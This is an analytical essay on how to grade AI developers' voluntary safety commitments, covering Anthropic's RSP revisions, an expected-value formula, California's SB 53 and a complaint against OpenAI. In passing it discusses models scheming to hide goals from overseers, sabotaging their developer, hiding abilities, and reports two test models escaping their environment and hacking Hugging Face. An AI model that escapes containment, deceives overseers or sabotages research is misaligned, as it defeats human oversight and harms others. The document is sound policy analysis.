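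In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that the board must consult about changes to the policy, the power to request reviews. By September Anthropic had also given outside evaluators permanent access to the company, which Amodei describes as like an employee's, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). Anthropic had by then gone well beyond what it was willing to promise in February, which is a reason not to treat a developer's first estimate of what it can achieve as final.

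Outside reviewers can reach a different answer from the developer's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

However, outsiders can't always show their reasons. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

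An outside assessor therefore has less reason to misjudge whether a model has crossed a threshold, but may face the same ambiguous evidence. If Anthropic had still been committed to pausing whenever it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed such a threshold, METR's finding might have been enough to require a pause. Outside assessment can make the judgment more honest, but pausing would still hurt the developer just as much. A developer in that position would have a strong reason to show its assessors less, or to rewrite the commitment before they finished.

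## The case for grading a commitment by its expected effect

People who prefer Alder care most about how much safety a commitment would bring, while those who prefer Birch care most about whether the developer will keep it. A grader can account for both by discounting the promised reduction in risk by the chance that the developer backs out.

This view is a reconstruction. No one seems to have defended it in full, but several people have used parts of it. Williams and Freund informally discounted Anthropic's pause commitment when they worried less about it because they had never much expected a pause. The closest written version is a footnote in which Alaga and colleagues multiply effectiveness, adherence and assurance. They weight each category, but the weights can't change the ranking because they scale every framework's score by the same factor. Their formula also gives a score of zero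 to a framework that the developer is certain to abandon, even if the framework did some good first.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano, who was refining and promoting the idea of RSPs at the time, separated how much a policy could reduce risk from whether developers would implement it. He thought a very good policy could cut the risk perhaps tenfold if implemented effectively, but his main worry was whether developers would do that.

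### The formula and an example

Written out, the view is:

value = pB + (1 − p)R

Here p is the likelihood that the developer keeps the commitment once it comes into force, and B is the reduction in risk if it does. R is the net value if it doesn't. R goes up with preparation the developer did while it still meant to comply, and with warning that others got from the published standard. It goes down with lost trust and harm to people who relied on the promise. B and R need the same units, such as percentage points off the chance of a catastrophe.

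Suppose an ambitious commitment has a B of 10 and a p of 0.3, and a modest one has a B of 4 and a p of 0.9. If a broken promise is worth nothing, R is 0 for both, so the ambitious commitment is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 and the modest one is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

The modest commitment scores slightly higher. The ambitious one would score higher if its p rose above 0.36, or if its p stayed at 0.3 and its R exceeded about 0.86 (the gap of 0.6 divided by the 0.7 chance of failure). With the same p and an R of −2, it would score only 1.6.

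Alder is a harder case because the outsider gave it only a one in ten chance of following through. With a B of 10, it would need an R of almost 2.9 to match Birch's 3.6.

But Birch's B is probably lower than 4, because B should count only what the promise adds to the measures already running. If Birch would have achieved three-quarters of the reduction without promising, its B is 1 and its promise is worth 0.9. Even Alder's long shot, at 1.0, is then slightly better. (Promising to keep existing measures is still worth something if the developer might otherwise drop them.)

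### Is a broken promise worth more or less than nothing?

Two graders might agree that the ambitious commitment has a B of 10 and a p of 0.3. One thinks a broken promise usually leaves useful work behind and sets R at 2. The other thinks it mostly misleads people and sets R at −2. As a result, only the first grader prefers the ambitious commitment to the modest one. The two disagree only about R, but they could argue at length about ambition and realism without noticing this.

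| R of the ambitious commitment | Its value when p is 0.3 | p it needs to beat the modest commitment's 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.6 | about 0.47 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.20 |

With these numbers, the sign of R matters most when p is between 0.20 and 0.47. Below that range both graders prefer the modest commitment, and above it both prefer the ambitious one. So someone who thinks Alder has a one in ten chance of keeping its commitment can prefer Birch's without a firm view on R, unless they think broken promises do a great deal of good.

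Much of the dispute over Anthropic's rewrite has this form. Christiano argued in the same 2023 post that even preliminary policies like Anthropic's reduced risk by creating urgency around protective measures. Some of the work on those measures could outlast the promise that prompted it. On the other side, Habryka wrote in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

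The distorted judgment that worries Karnofsky does harm even if the developer keeps the commitment, so a grader who agrees with him should lower B as well as R.

### Relaxing with notice and breaching in silence

R also depends on how openly the developer departs from a commitment. If it announces that it is relaxing the commitment, people can object, change their plans or press for regulation, but they go on relying on a safeguard that isn't there if it breaches the commitment quietly. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke its promises, but he considers doing so officially more honest than breaking them silently later.

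To allow for this, a grader can replace the single R with an average:

R = qN + (1 − q)S

Suppose a commitment is worth N = 2 if the developer relaxes it with notice and S = −4 if the developer breaches it in silence, and let q be the chance of notice if the developer doesn't keep the commitment. The ambitious commitment is then worth 4.4 if notice is certain and 0.2 if silence is certain. It beats the modest commitment's 3.6 only if q is above about 0.81. Whether a developer tends to give notice can therefore matter as much to the grade as whether it tends to keep its commitments.

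Published evidence suggests that developers' explanations of their revisions leave out many of the changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of safety frameworks with what the developers had published about the changes. Eight of the revisions came with some explanation. A reader of those explanations could not have identified 64% of the 392 material changes. The share was 70% for changes that weakened a commitment and 52% for changes that strengthened one. The overall figure falls to 30% if an explanation only has to mention the general kind of commitment that changed. Language models did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently.

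A developer can also explain one change without disclosing others. Anthropic explained at length in 2026 why it was loosening its unilateral commitments. But Zhu counted 86 material changes in that revision, and the explanation didn't mention 27 of them, even in general terms. California's law and the European Union's code of practice both require some explanation of changes, but neither requires a list of every commitment that changed.

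These percentages are not estimates of q, because an unannounced revision falls somewhere between N and S. A developer that rewrites its framework without mentioning a change has still published the new text, and a patient reader can compare the two versions, whereas a breach inside the company may leave no public trace. An unannounced revision is probably closer to N for a journalist who monitors the documents, and closer to S for an employee who read the policy once and trusted it.

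### How ambitious should a commitment be?

The example treats p and B as separate numbers, but a more demanding commitment is usually harder for a developer to keep, as deeper tariff cuts were for governments in the model by Downs and colleagues.

Regulators face a version of this problem when they can't afford to make every firm comply. Jones (1989) reports in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* that the economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser advised such regulators to usually choose a less strict standard than they would if they could get every firm to comply.

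The two commitments in the example show why. Suppose a developer could also choose any commitment between them, and that each extra point of B lowers p by 0.1. If R is 0, the two original commitments are still worth 3.6 and 3.0, but one with a B of 6.5 and a p of 0.65 is worth about 4.2, the most of any available. In general, when R is 0, raising B by 1% increases the expected effect as long as p falls by less than 1%. In this example, p falls by more than that once B is above 6.5.

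R affects the best B only modestly. If R is the same for every commitment in the range, each one-unit increase in R raises the best B by half a unit. An R of 2 puts the best commitment at 7.5, and an R of −2 puts it at 5.5. R would have to be 7 for the most ambitious commitment to be the best choice. A broken promise would then be worth 70% as much as a kept one, which few people who defend broken promises would claim.

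A real developer's p is unlikely to fall in a straight line as commitments get stricter. If p barely falls, the strictest commitment is best. If it drops sharply at some point, perhaps where the developer would have to stop training, the best commitment is just short of that point.

Jones shows that the advice to regulators also depends on how the penalty is calculated. Viscusi and Zeckhauser assumed a lump sum, which a firm pays whether it misses the standard by a little or a lot. A firm that can't reach a strict standard then has no reason to get close to it. If the penalty grows with the shortfall, each improvement lowers it, so a strict standard may do some good even when firms miss it.

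Critics who treat all broken promises alike penalise an AI developer as much for narrowly missing a target as for making no progress towards it. A grader who gave partial credit for partial work would give Alder a reason to keep improving its security after it realised it would miss its target.

### Guessing at the numbers

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave an unusually explicit estimate of this kind in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*. A high-assurance safety case is a structured, auditable argument that an AI system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He suggests that this might require a company's total risk over its lifetime to be below 0.25%. If, within four years, companies build AI that outperforms top human experts, he puts their chance of making such a case at under 20%.

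He has two main reasons. The company would have to protect its weights from the most capable states, which he doubts any company could do in that time. It would also have to deal with scheming, in which a model hides its real goals from its overseers. He thinks the available tests could not rule this out with much confidence, even if the results looked good. He also doesn't expect any company to hold back on its own from building such AI just because it couldn't make the case.

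No company had clearly promised a high-assurance safety case, so Greenblatt's figure is not a value of p for any actual commitment. But he concludes, as the formula would suggest, that people who support Anthropic because they expect it to pause should reconsider.

His estimate comes with more reasoning than most, but it is still one person's judgment. Graders who rely on documents have little evidence, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal processes. In the example, which commitment is better changes when p moves from 0.30 to 0.37, and nobody can estimate p that precisely.

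B is no easier to estimate. A commenter on Christiano's post called the tenfold reduction "wild" and, after some discussion, guessed about 1.25-fold, which would remove 20% of the risk instead of 90%. They differed partly because Christiano was imagining international coordination to regulate AI. One developer acting alone would presumably achieve much less, so a grader shouldn't credit its commitment with the benefit of a policy that everyone follows.

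Greenblatt gives a reason to think that B could be negative. He thinks it would often be a mistake for a relatively responsible company to pause alone, because it could otherwise use its more powerful AI to reduce the risk from other developers. If he is right, a low p counts in favor of a pause commitment. A grader has to decide whether he is right before discounting by p.

A single p can also hide when a developer would keep its word. Suppose two futures are equally likely. Keeping the commitment is worth 18 in the one where the danger is severe, and 2 in the one where it is mild. If the developer has a 0.5 chance of keeping the commitment in the severe case and a 0.1 chance in the mild one, p still averages 0.3 and B still averages 10. But with R at 0, the commitment is worth 4.6 instead of the 3.0 those averages give. With the two chances swapped, it is worth only 1.4.

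Greenblatt gives some support to the more hopeful version. He thinks companies probably wouldn't pause over a 5% annual existential risk, but at least some would if their leaders thought the risk was above 50%. The less hopeful version is also plausible, because the most dangerous models may also be the most profitable, which would make the commitment hardest to keep when it mattered most.

With this much uncertainty, the formula can't rank two commitments whose values are close. It is more useful for showing what someone must believe to prefer one of them. For example, anyone who prefers Alder's commitment at a one-in-ten chance of being kept must think either that Alder's broken promise would be worth a lot or that Birch's kept one would add very little.

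### Does discounting excuse unreliable developers?

A developer that often breaks its word will get a low p, and people will be less upset when it does so again. Low expectations could become self-fulfilling, because a developer feels less pressure to keep a promise that nobody is counting on.

Discounting does penalise unreliability when a developer makes a promise. With B at 10 and R at 0, a developer with a p of 0.6 earns twice the credit of one with a p of 0.3. But it would be a mistake for the grader to use p again to decide how much blame the developer deserves for failing. A bank may charge a risky borrower more interest, but the borrower still owes the whole debt. Likewise, a grader can give Alder little credit for its promise today and still hold it to the full promise when the threshold arrives.

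The objection is more serious when a developer uses the formula to choose its own commitments. An outsider can only forecast p, but the developer partly controls it and could raise it by hiring security staff early or setting aside money for a pause. If Alder's leaders say they should promise less because they probably won't follow through, they are treating their own future decision as something outside their control. Before accepting a low p as a reason for a modest promise, a grader should ask how much of it comes from technical difficulty and how much from what the company is willing to spend.

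### When half a safeguard achieves nothing

The example gives the modest commitment 40% of the ambitious one's benefit, as though risk fell in proportion to effort, which may not be true. If a foreign state steals Birch's model, keeping ordinary criminals out does nothing to protect the people that state threatens. Greenblatt thinks that even a company content to show that its existential risk was below 5% would probably need security against the most capable states. On that view, Birch's measures do little to prevent the worst outcomes.

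Even low confidence in this view can change the ranking. With R at 0, the modest commitment loses its lead if there is a one in six chance that it achieves nothing, because five-sixths of 3.6 is 3.0.

Sometimes, though, the first measures provide most of the benefit. A simple filter might stop most of the amateurs who would misuse a model, because many will give up at the first obstacle. If the modest commitment brought 7 of the 10 points instead of 4, it would be worth 6.3, and the ambitious one would need an R of more than 4.7 to match it. A grader probably has to judge how much the first measures help separately for each risk, since partial protection can discourage many casual attackers but may barely slow a determined one.

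Anyone who believes that half a safeguard achieves nothing must also believe this of the security Alder leaves behind if it gives up halfway. On that view, Alder's broken promise could still be useful as a warning, or as a start for whoever finishes the work, but it would give no protection in the meantime.

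## The case for crediting only commitments that outsiders can enforce

Some critics give neither Alder nor Birch much credit, because either company can delete its promise on the day it becomes inconvenient. They would save credit for commitments that someone outside the company can enforce.

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) gave supporters of this position a good example. One critic wrote that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". On this view, Anthropic should have told people from the start that the RSP was an internal document, published for transparency, and that the company was not promising to keep it for any length of time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that he had never believed in the policy at all and asked people to remember that he had been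 right to call it empty.

Habryka's complaint is narrower. He says Anthropic's employees had told him that the company would revise the policy as it learned what an effective one looked like. He considers this drastically different from a policy that holds only if competitors adopt something similar. He thinks Anthropic could have stated that condition directly in the policy if it had meant to include it.

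### When a deletable promise changes anything

If a developer keeps each safeguard only as long as it wants to, its written policy doesn't constrain it, and an outsider would learn more from studying its leaders and finances. This applies to Birch's modest promise as much as to Alder's strict one.

The argument assumes that a developer loses nothing by dropping a promise, which is rarely quite true. Let b be what a safeguard is worth to the developer, K what it costs, and c what the developer would lose by withdrawing its promise, such as trust or staff. The developer installs the safeguard if K is less than b, or less than b + c if it has promised to. The promise therefore makes a difference only when K lies between b and b + c.

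For example, suppose a safeguard is worth $500 million to a developer, and withdrawing its promise to install the safeguard would cost it $300 million. If the safeguard costs $400 million, the developer would install it even without the promise. At $600 million, the developer installs it only because of the promise. At $2 billion, it withdraws the promise. So a promise that the developer is free to delete can still get it to take moderately expensive measures, but it makes no difference to cheap ones and very little to something as expensive as Alder's halt to training.

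If c is zero, the middle range disappears and Yudkowsky is right. Karnofsky thinks c is well above zero. He replied that "we can revise anytime" does not remotely describe a change that took him a year of effort. But most of that effort took place inside Anthropic, where outsiders had no say in how hard the change should be.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI, including American medical device rules and the EU's AI Act, on six criteria from political theory. The voluntary commitments of leading AI developers do worst, failing four of the six. One is accountability, which requires that outsiders can see what a company does and that a competent body can make the company justify itself and can impose consequences. Rost finds that voluntary commitments meet none of these conditions. The developers define the risks, run the tests and interpret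 the results. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, in ways that some observers thought weakened it, no outside body could object or demand reasons.

Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgment. Rost also can't tell whether voluntary commitments fail because the models are so capable or because the commitments are voluntary. The second explanation would favor the enforceability view, because lawmakers can make commitments binding.

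### What embarrassment can do

Karnofsky never expected safety policies to be ironclad. He originally hoped that a company would work hard to meet a standard it had publicly associated with safety, because falling short would be embarrassing. A public goal also helps inside the company, because the staff needed for a safeguard often report to different managers and have other priorities.

Even harsh critics accept some of this. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic now has no commitments, "only statements of intent", but that its old, softly binding commitments were very good for safety while the company treated breaking them as a serious matter. Another commenter replied to Yudkowsky that a policy can be insufficient without being empty.

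But embarrassment only works on people who can feel it, and Karnofsky relies on staff who care about safety. He has never thought it a good goal to write a policy that would improve a company where nobody cares about safety. People who want enforcement worry most about that kind of company, and also about what happens to a more careful one when its leaders change, so to some extent the two sides are talking about different developers.

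### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires more than incident reporting, although Rost treats it as an incident-reporting law. Most of the duties in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of model weights and the use of outside assessors.

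The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, but statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

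Earlier drafts of the law were tougher. A California Assembly analysis lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million among the late changes. Another Assembly analysis describes a requirement, absent from the final law, for audits of companies against their own safety protocols starting in 2030.

New York's legislature also began with a stronger bill. As the legislature passed it, the RAISE Act would have required companies to have reasonable safeguards and barred them from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The industry group CCIA says the bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition of an amendment. The privacy association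 IAPP reports that the amendment brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since enacted a broadly similar law.

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but it spells out duties that are binding under the EU's AI Act. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike California's law, the code requires that the risks be acceptable, though developers largely judge that for themselves.

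### A fine for breaching, none for rewriting

SB 53 addresses part of Rost's complaint, because an outside body can now punish a developer for ignoring its published framework. It also makes a breach harder to hide, because it lets employees who work on serious risks report a suspected violation to the Attorney General and bars the company from retaliating against them.

But the law barely restricts developers from rewriting their commitments. Alder faces a fine if it fails to protect its model as promised, but not if it first replaces the promise with a weaker one and publishes its reasons. Nobody has to approve those reasons, and Alder has 30 days after the change to publish them, so it could presumably weaken its framework, release the model and explain itself a few weeks later.

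SB 53 hardly discourages developers from withdrawing a promise (it barely raises c), but it does discourage them from breaking one quietly. A developer that has decided not to keep a commitment therefore has more reason to say so publicly, which makes a broken promise less harmful but does little to prevent one.

Many enforceable agreements also let members leave. Rost rates international nuclear inspections as strong on accountability, even though any country can leave the treaty behind them. But a country has to give 90 days' notice before it leaves, while a developer in California can give notice after it weakens its policy. A law that required 90 days' notice before any weakening took effect would let people object while it could still matter. It would also slow down a developer that had found a real mistake in its policy.

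The fine is also small. For the smallest company that SB 53 fully covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Several violations would cost more, and being found to have broken a safety law would probably hurt a company more than the fine. But the penalty won't make Alder halt training if halting would cost it billions.

A law also enforces only what its text covers. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state's AI safety law, SB 53, counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott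 Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, now considers the gap a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training, but the legislative session was in its last days. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, said the state still had to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be.

### Does the law reward modest wording?

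SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its framework but sets no minimum for the safeguards in it. The Attorney General could take action against Alder for breaking its promise to keep out a foreign state's spies, but Birch's framework contains no similar promise to enforce. The legally safest course for Alder is therefore to copy Birch's framework, or at least to change "will" to "aims to" in its own.

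This side effect may be weaker than it looks, because a fine too small to hold Alder to a strict promise may also be too small to deter it from making one. The embarrassment of an official finding is probably the bigger worry, and it pushes in the same direction as the fine.

Anthropic's conduct fits the concern but doesn't prove it. Williams and Freund mention in a footnote that the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, but its best-known promises are in the RSP, which it rewrote soon afterwards. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay pointed out that California and New York already required developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and asked what regulation would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitments. A law would have needed to fix the content of a framework or restrict how a developer could change it, and neither state had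 done so.

A company may have innocent reasons for keeping two documents. The law prescribes ten topics, and the company may not want to reorganise its whole safety policy around them. Having a separate voluntary document may even keep its commitments ambitious, because it can set itself a hard goal there without risking a fine for missing it. Anthropic might have promised less if it had been forced to put everything in one enforceable document.

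A grader could mistakenly credit one document with the other's legal force. The claim "Anthropic's safety framework is legally binding" may be true of the compliance framework and mostly false of the RSP. Even this distinction is uncertain, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the RSP seems to fit. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer publishes about how it manages those risks. A sincere promise that the company later withdrew would probably not count as misleading, but one it never meant to keep might.

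The law also strengthens an objection to crediting only enforceable commitments. Birch could copy its existing measures into a framework that California can enforce, and a grader who applied the view strictly would give it full credit, even though the promise would change almost nothing Birch does. Enforcement makes a developer more likely to keep a commitment, but it doesn't show how much risk the commitment removes.

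### The complaint against OpenAI

The first public test of SB 53 came about a month after it took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, meaning it might enable significant harm. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes what followed.

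The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law. The framework called for extra safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It judged from indirect tests and its internal experts' opinion that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report published with the model.

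Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already led the rankings for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project also said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

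The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty seems to have been made public since. Counting the case as either a proven breach or a kept commitment would be a mistake.

The dispute does show how much an enforceable promise depends on its wording. It was about whether one condition or two had to be met before the safeguards were required, and OpenAI both interpreted the condition and ran the tests for it. A court could in principle reject OpenAI's reading, but The Midas Project can't bring the case itself. The group would have had nothing to complain about if OpenAI had written a vaguer framework or never mentioned these safeguards, and other companies' lawyers have probably noticed that.

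The law still did some good. It gave a small watchdog a reason to compare the release with the framework, and it made the complaint serious enough that OpenAI explained itself to a national magazine. Less happened after Anthropic's revision in May 2025, when, as Rost says, nobody outside could demand an answer. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. Companies can choose their own plan and change it as needed, as long as they don't violate it or lie about it.

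### Setting the standard from outside

The obvious remedy for modest wording is to have someone other than the developer write the standard. ARI wants federal agencies to have the power to set minimum safety measures and enforce them. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, has also called for a national law with mandatory standards and a mechanism for pausing.

Lehane expected such a law in early 2027, when a new Congress arrives. But in August Congress was deadlocked, according to The Next Web, and the Trump administration had been trying to stop states from acting on their own.

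Mandatory standards have costs that a voluntary promise doesn't. OpenAI said that strengthening security around its training and testing caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the company AI Squared, told Fortune (2026) that competitors may be less able to absorb such costs if California adopts the expanded rules OpenAI proposed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the state laws, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

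A legislature that wrote the standards would also have to choose between ambitious ones like Alder's and achievable ones like Birch's. If it required protection from a leading state's spies, which no company can yet provide, it would effectively ban the models that need it. Collman and colleagues would welcome that. If it required only what companies already do, which Karnofsky says lawmakers find much easier, it would turn Birch's promises into law and leave most of the risk in place. But a legislature could bind every developer in its jurisdiction, which would make Alder's main excuse for backing out, that its competitors had promised nothing similar, much weaker.

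## Anthropic's commitments that were relaxed before they fell due

A developer's record is partial evidence of how likely it is to keep a demanding promise, and Anthropic's record is unusually full. Anthropic has published nine versions of the RSP since September 2023, most with a public summary of what changed. Most versions both added and removed commitments. But several of the commitments that Anthropic removed or weakened would soon have required it to spend staff time or money, or to forgo a release, and these are the most useful to a grader.

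### The promise to define ASL-4

The first RSP described ASL-2 and ASL-3 and left the higher levels for later. Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and to do the same for each level after that. The benefit was that the company would write the rules for a dangerous model before it had built the model and wanted to release it.

*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, from the online publication Obsolete, explains that the promise had two parts. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would define the abilities that called for ASL-4. It would also define "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was getting close to those abilities.

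Anthropic abandoned this promise in two steps. In October 2024 it redefined an ASL, which had covered both models and safeguards, as only a set of safeguards that separate capability thresholds would bring into force. In that month's version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic wrote that it was still "currently working on defining" the thresholds for ASL-4. In March 2025 it dropped the promise outright. It explained in the changelog of version 3.0 of the policy (2026) that defining each level in advance "would add unnecessary complexity", because thresholds don't fall naturally into discrete levels. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

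On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. When Obsolete asked about the missing definition, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, although the changelog dates the decision to March. The company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. This was broadly true, since in March it had added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and had split its AI research threshold in two. But the policy contained no warning-sign tests, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards.

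Anthropic may have dropped the promise too late. The original deadline was the start of training on an ASL-3 model, and the company had very likely begun training Opus 4 before the March revision, because the model came out less than eight weeks later. In its defence, Anthropic didn't know that it had an ASL-3 model, since it had applied the safeguards only as a precaution.

A reader of Obsolete's article objected, fairly, that Anthropic had replaced the promise, not just deleted it, and had recorded this in the changelog. But the old promise required the next set of rules to exist before the model did, whereas Anthropic now reconsiders its thresholds when it upgrades, which is likely to be when a new model is waiting for release. The record was also easy to miss, because Anthropic mentioned the new commitment on its public summary page but not the one it replaced. Readers had to open the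 policy's changelog or a marked-up copy to find the old one.

Anthropic relaxed other commitments in October 2024. In 2023, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have triggered ASL-3. Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought such abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3. It also stopped promising to protect its ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. But it added the first threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.

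With the same revision, Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the first policy. One was the round of tests that finished three days late. It had also changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy to match, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities from its tests, and failed to design one set of tests to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk at most, and it may well be right. But in three of the four cases it also changed or reworded the rule, and a grader who checked the company only against the new version would have found nothing wrong.

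### The insider footnote

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard, which covers theft of model weights. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly employees whom a very capable foreign government had recruited or coerced. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and, more importantly, all other sophisticated insiders. The standard therefore no longer required Anthropic to stop a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights.

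Anthropic called this "a minor revision". It argued in the changelog that leaving out the insiders barely changed the risk, because few employees were capable of stealing the weights. ASL-3 was supposed to stop large numbers of people from getting help with weapons from a model without safeguards. Anthropic argued that people were more likely to get this help through a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft. At the lower of the two AI research thresholds, it mostly feared that a model would sabotage the company from inside, and theft of the weights had little effect on that risk.

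This is reasonable up to a point, but a single employee could copy the weights and put them online, giving everyone a model whose safeguards they could remove. Theft is less likely if few employees are capable of it, but it is no less harmful, and Anthropic gave no figures for the likelihood or the harm.

The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic might not have met the standard on 22 May if it had left the footnote alone. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that staff disagreed about whether the standard covered such employees. If it did, Anthropic was probably about to miss its own standard and changed it instead; otherwise, the company only wrote down what it had meant all along. Nobody outside Anthropic has the evidence to decide which reading was right.

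In 2026, Anthropic brought insiders back into the policy under a much stricter but non-binding standard. It now recommends that developers of the most capable models be able to contain even "malicious employees", including the chief executive.

### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the policy's central commitment. Anthropic had called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version has two columns for each threshold. One lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

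| Subject | Anthropic's commitment before | Anthropic's commitment after |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards are ready | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Theft by states | Reach ASL-4 security at the higher thresholds | Run ambitious security research, and recommend the protection to the industry |
| Risks from misaligned models | Make a written case once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Describe the risks in regular reports, and recommend a "strong argument" to the industry |
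| ASL-3 safeguards | Keep them in place for models that may need them | "Maintain or improve" them |

The pause commitment still applies in two situations, described in an appendix. In the first, Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could strongly argue that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it would delay until it had matched them. Neither situation covers a close race in which even one leading competitor is careless. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

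Williams and Freund describe this as a change in Anthropic's starting point. It used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. They also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the modest commitments it still makes on its own. Like any company, Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and in April it added a clarification saying so.

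The change to security concerned RAND Security Level 4, named after the American research organisation that devised the scale. A developer at this level could protect its model weights from state-level thieves. Anthropic's old policy called this ASL-4 security. Anthropic now recommends roughly this level to the whole industry, both for models that could help experts create new biological weapons and for models that could greatly accelerate research. For the first kind, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the second, it promises "moonshot R&D for security", meaning ambitious and possibly unconventional projects to defend against the best-resourced attackers. It had launched these projects by April, but completing them all would not guarantee that it could keep out a state.

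Anthropic also moved the written case about misaligned models to the industry column and removed the threshold that triggered it. It now recommends a "strong argument" instead, at what used to be the higher of its two thresholds for AI research. But it kept some of the underlying work. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had separately promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published such a report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, although it had judged that the formal requirement didn't apply. In the rewrite it then added a category for models with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and promised to describe their abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. Anthropic therefore still has to tell the public about these dangers, but no longer has to show that it has reduced them to an acceptable level.

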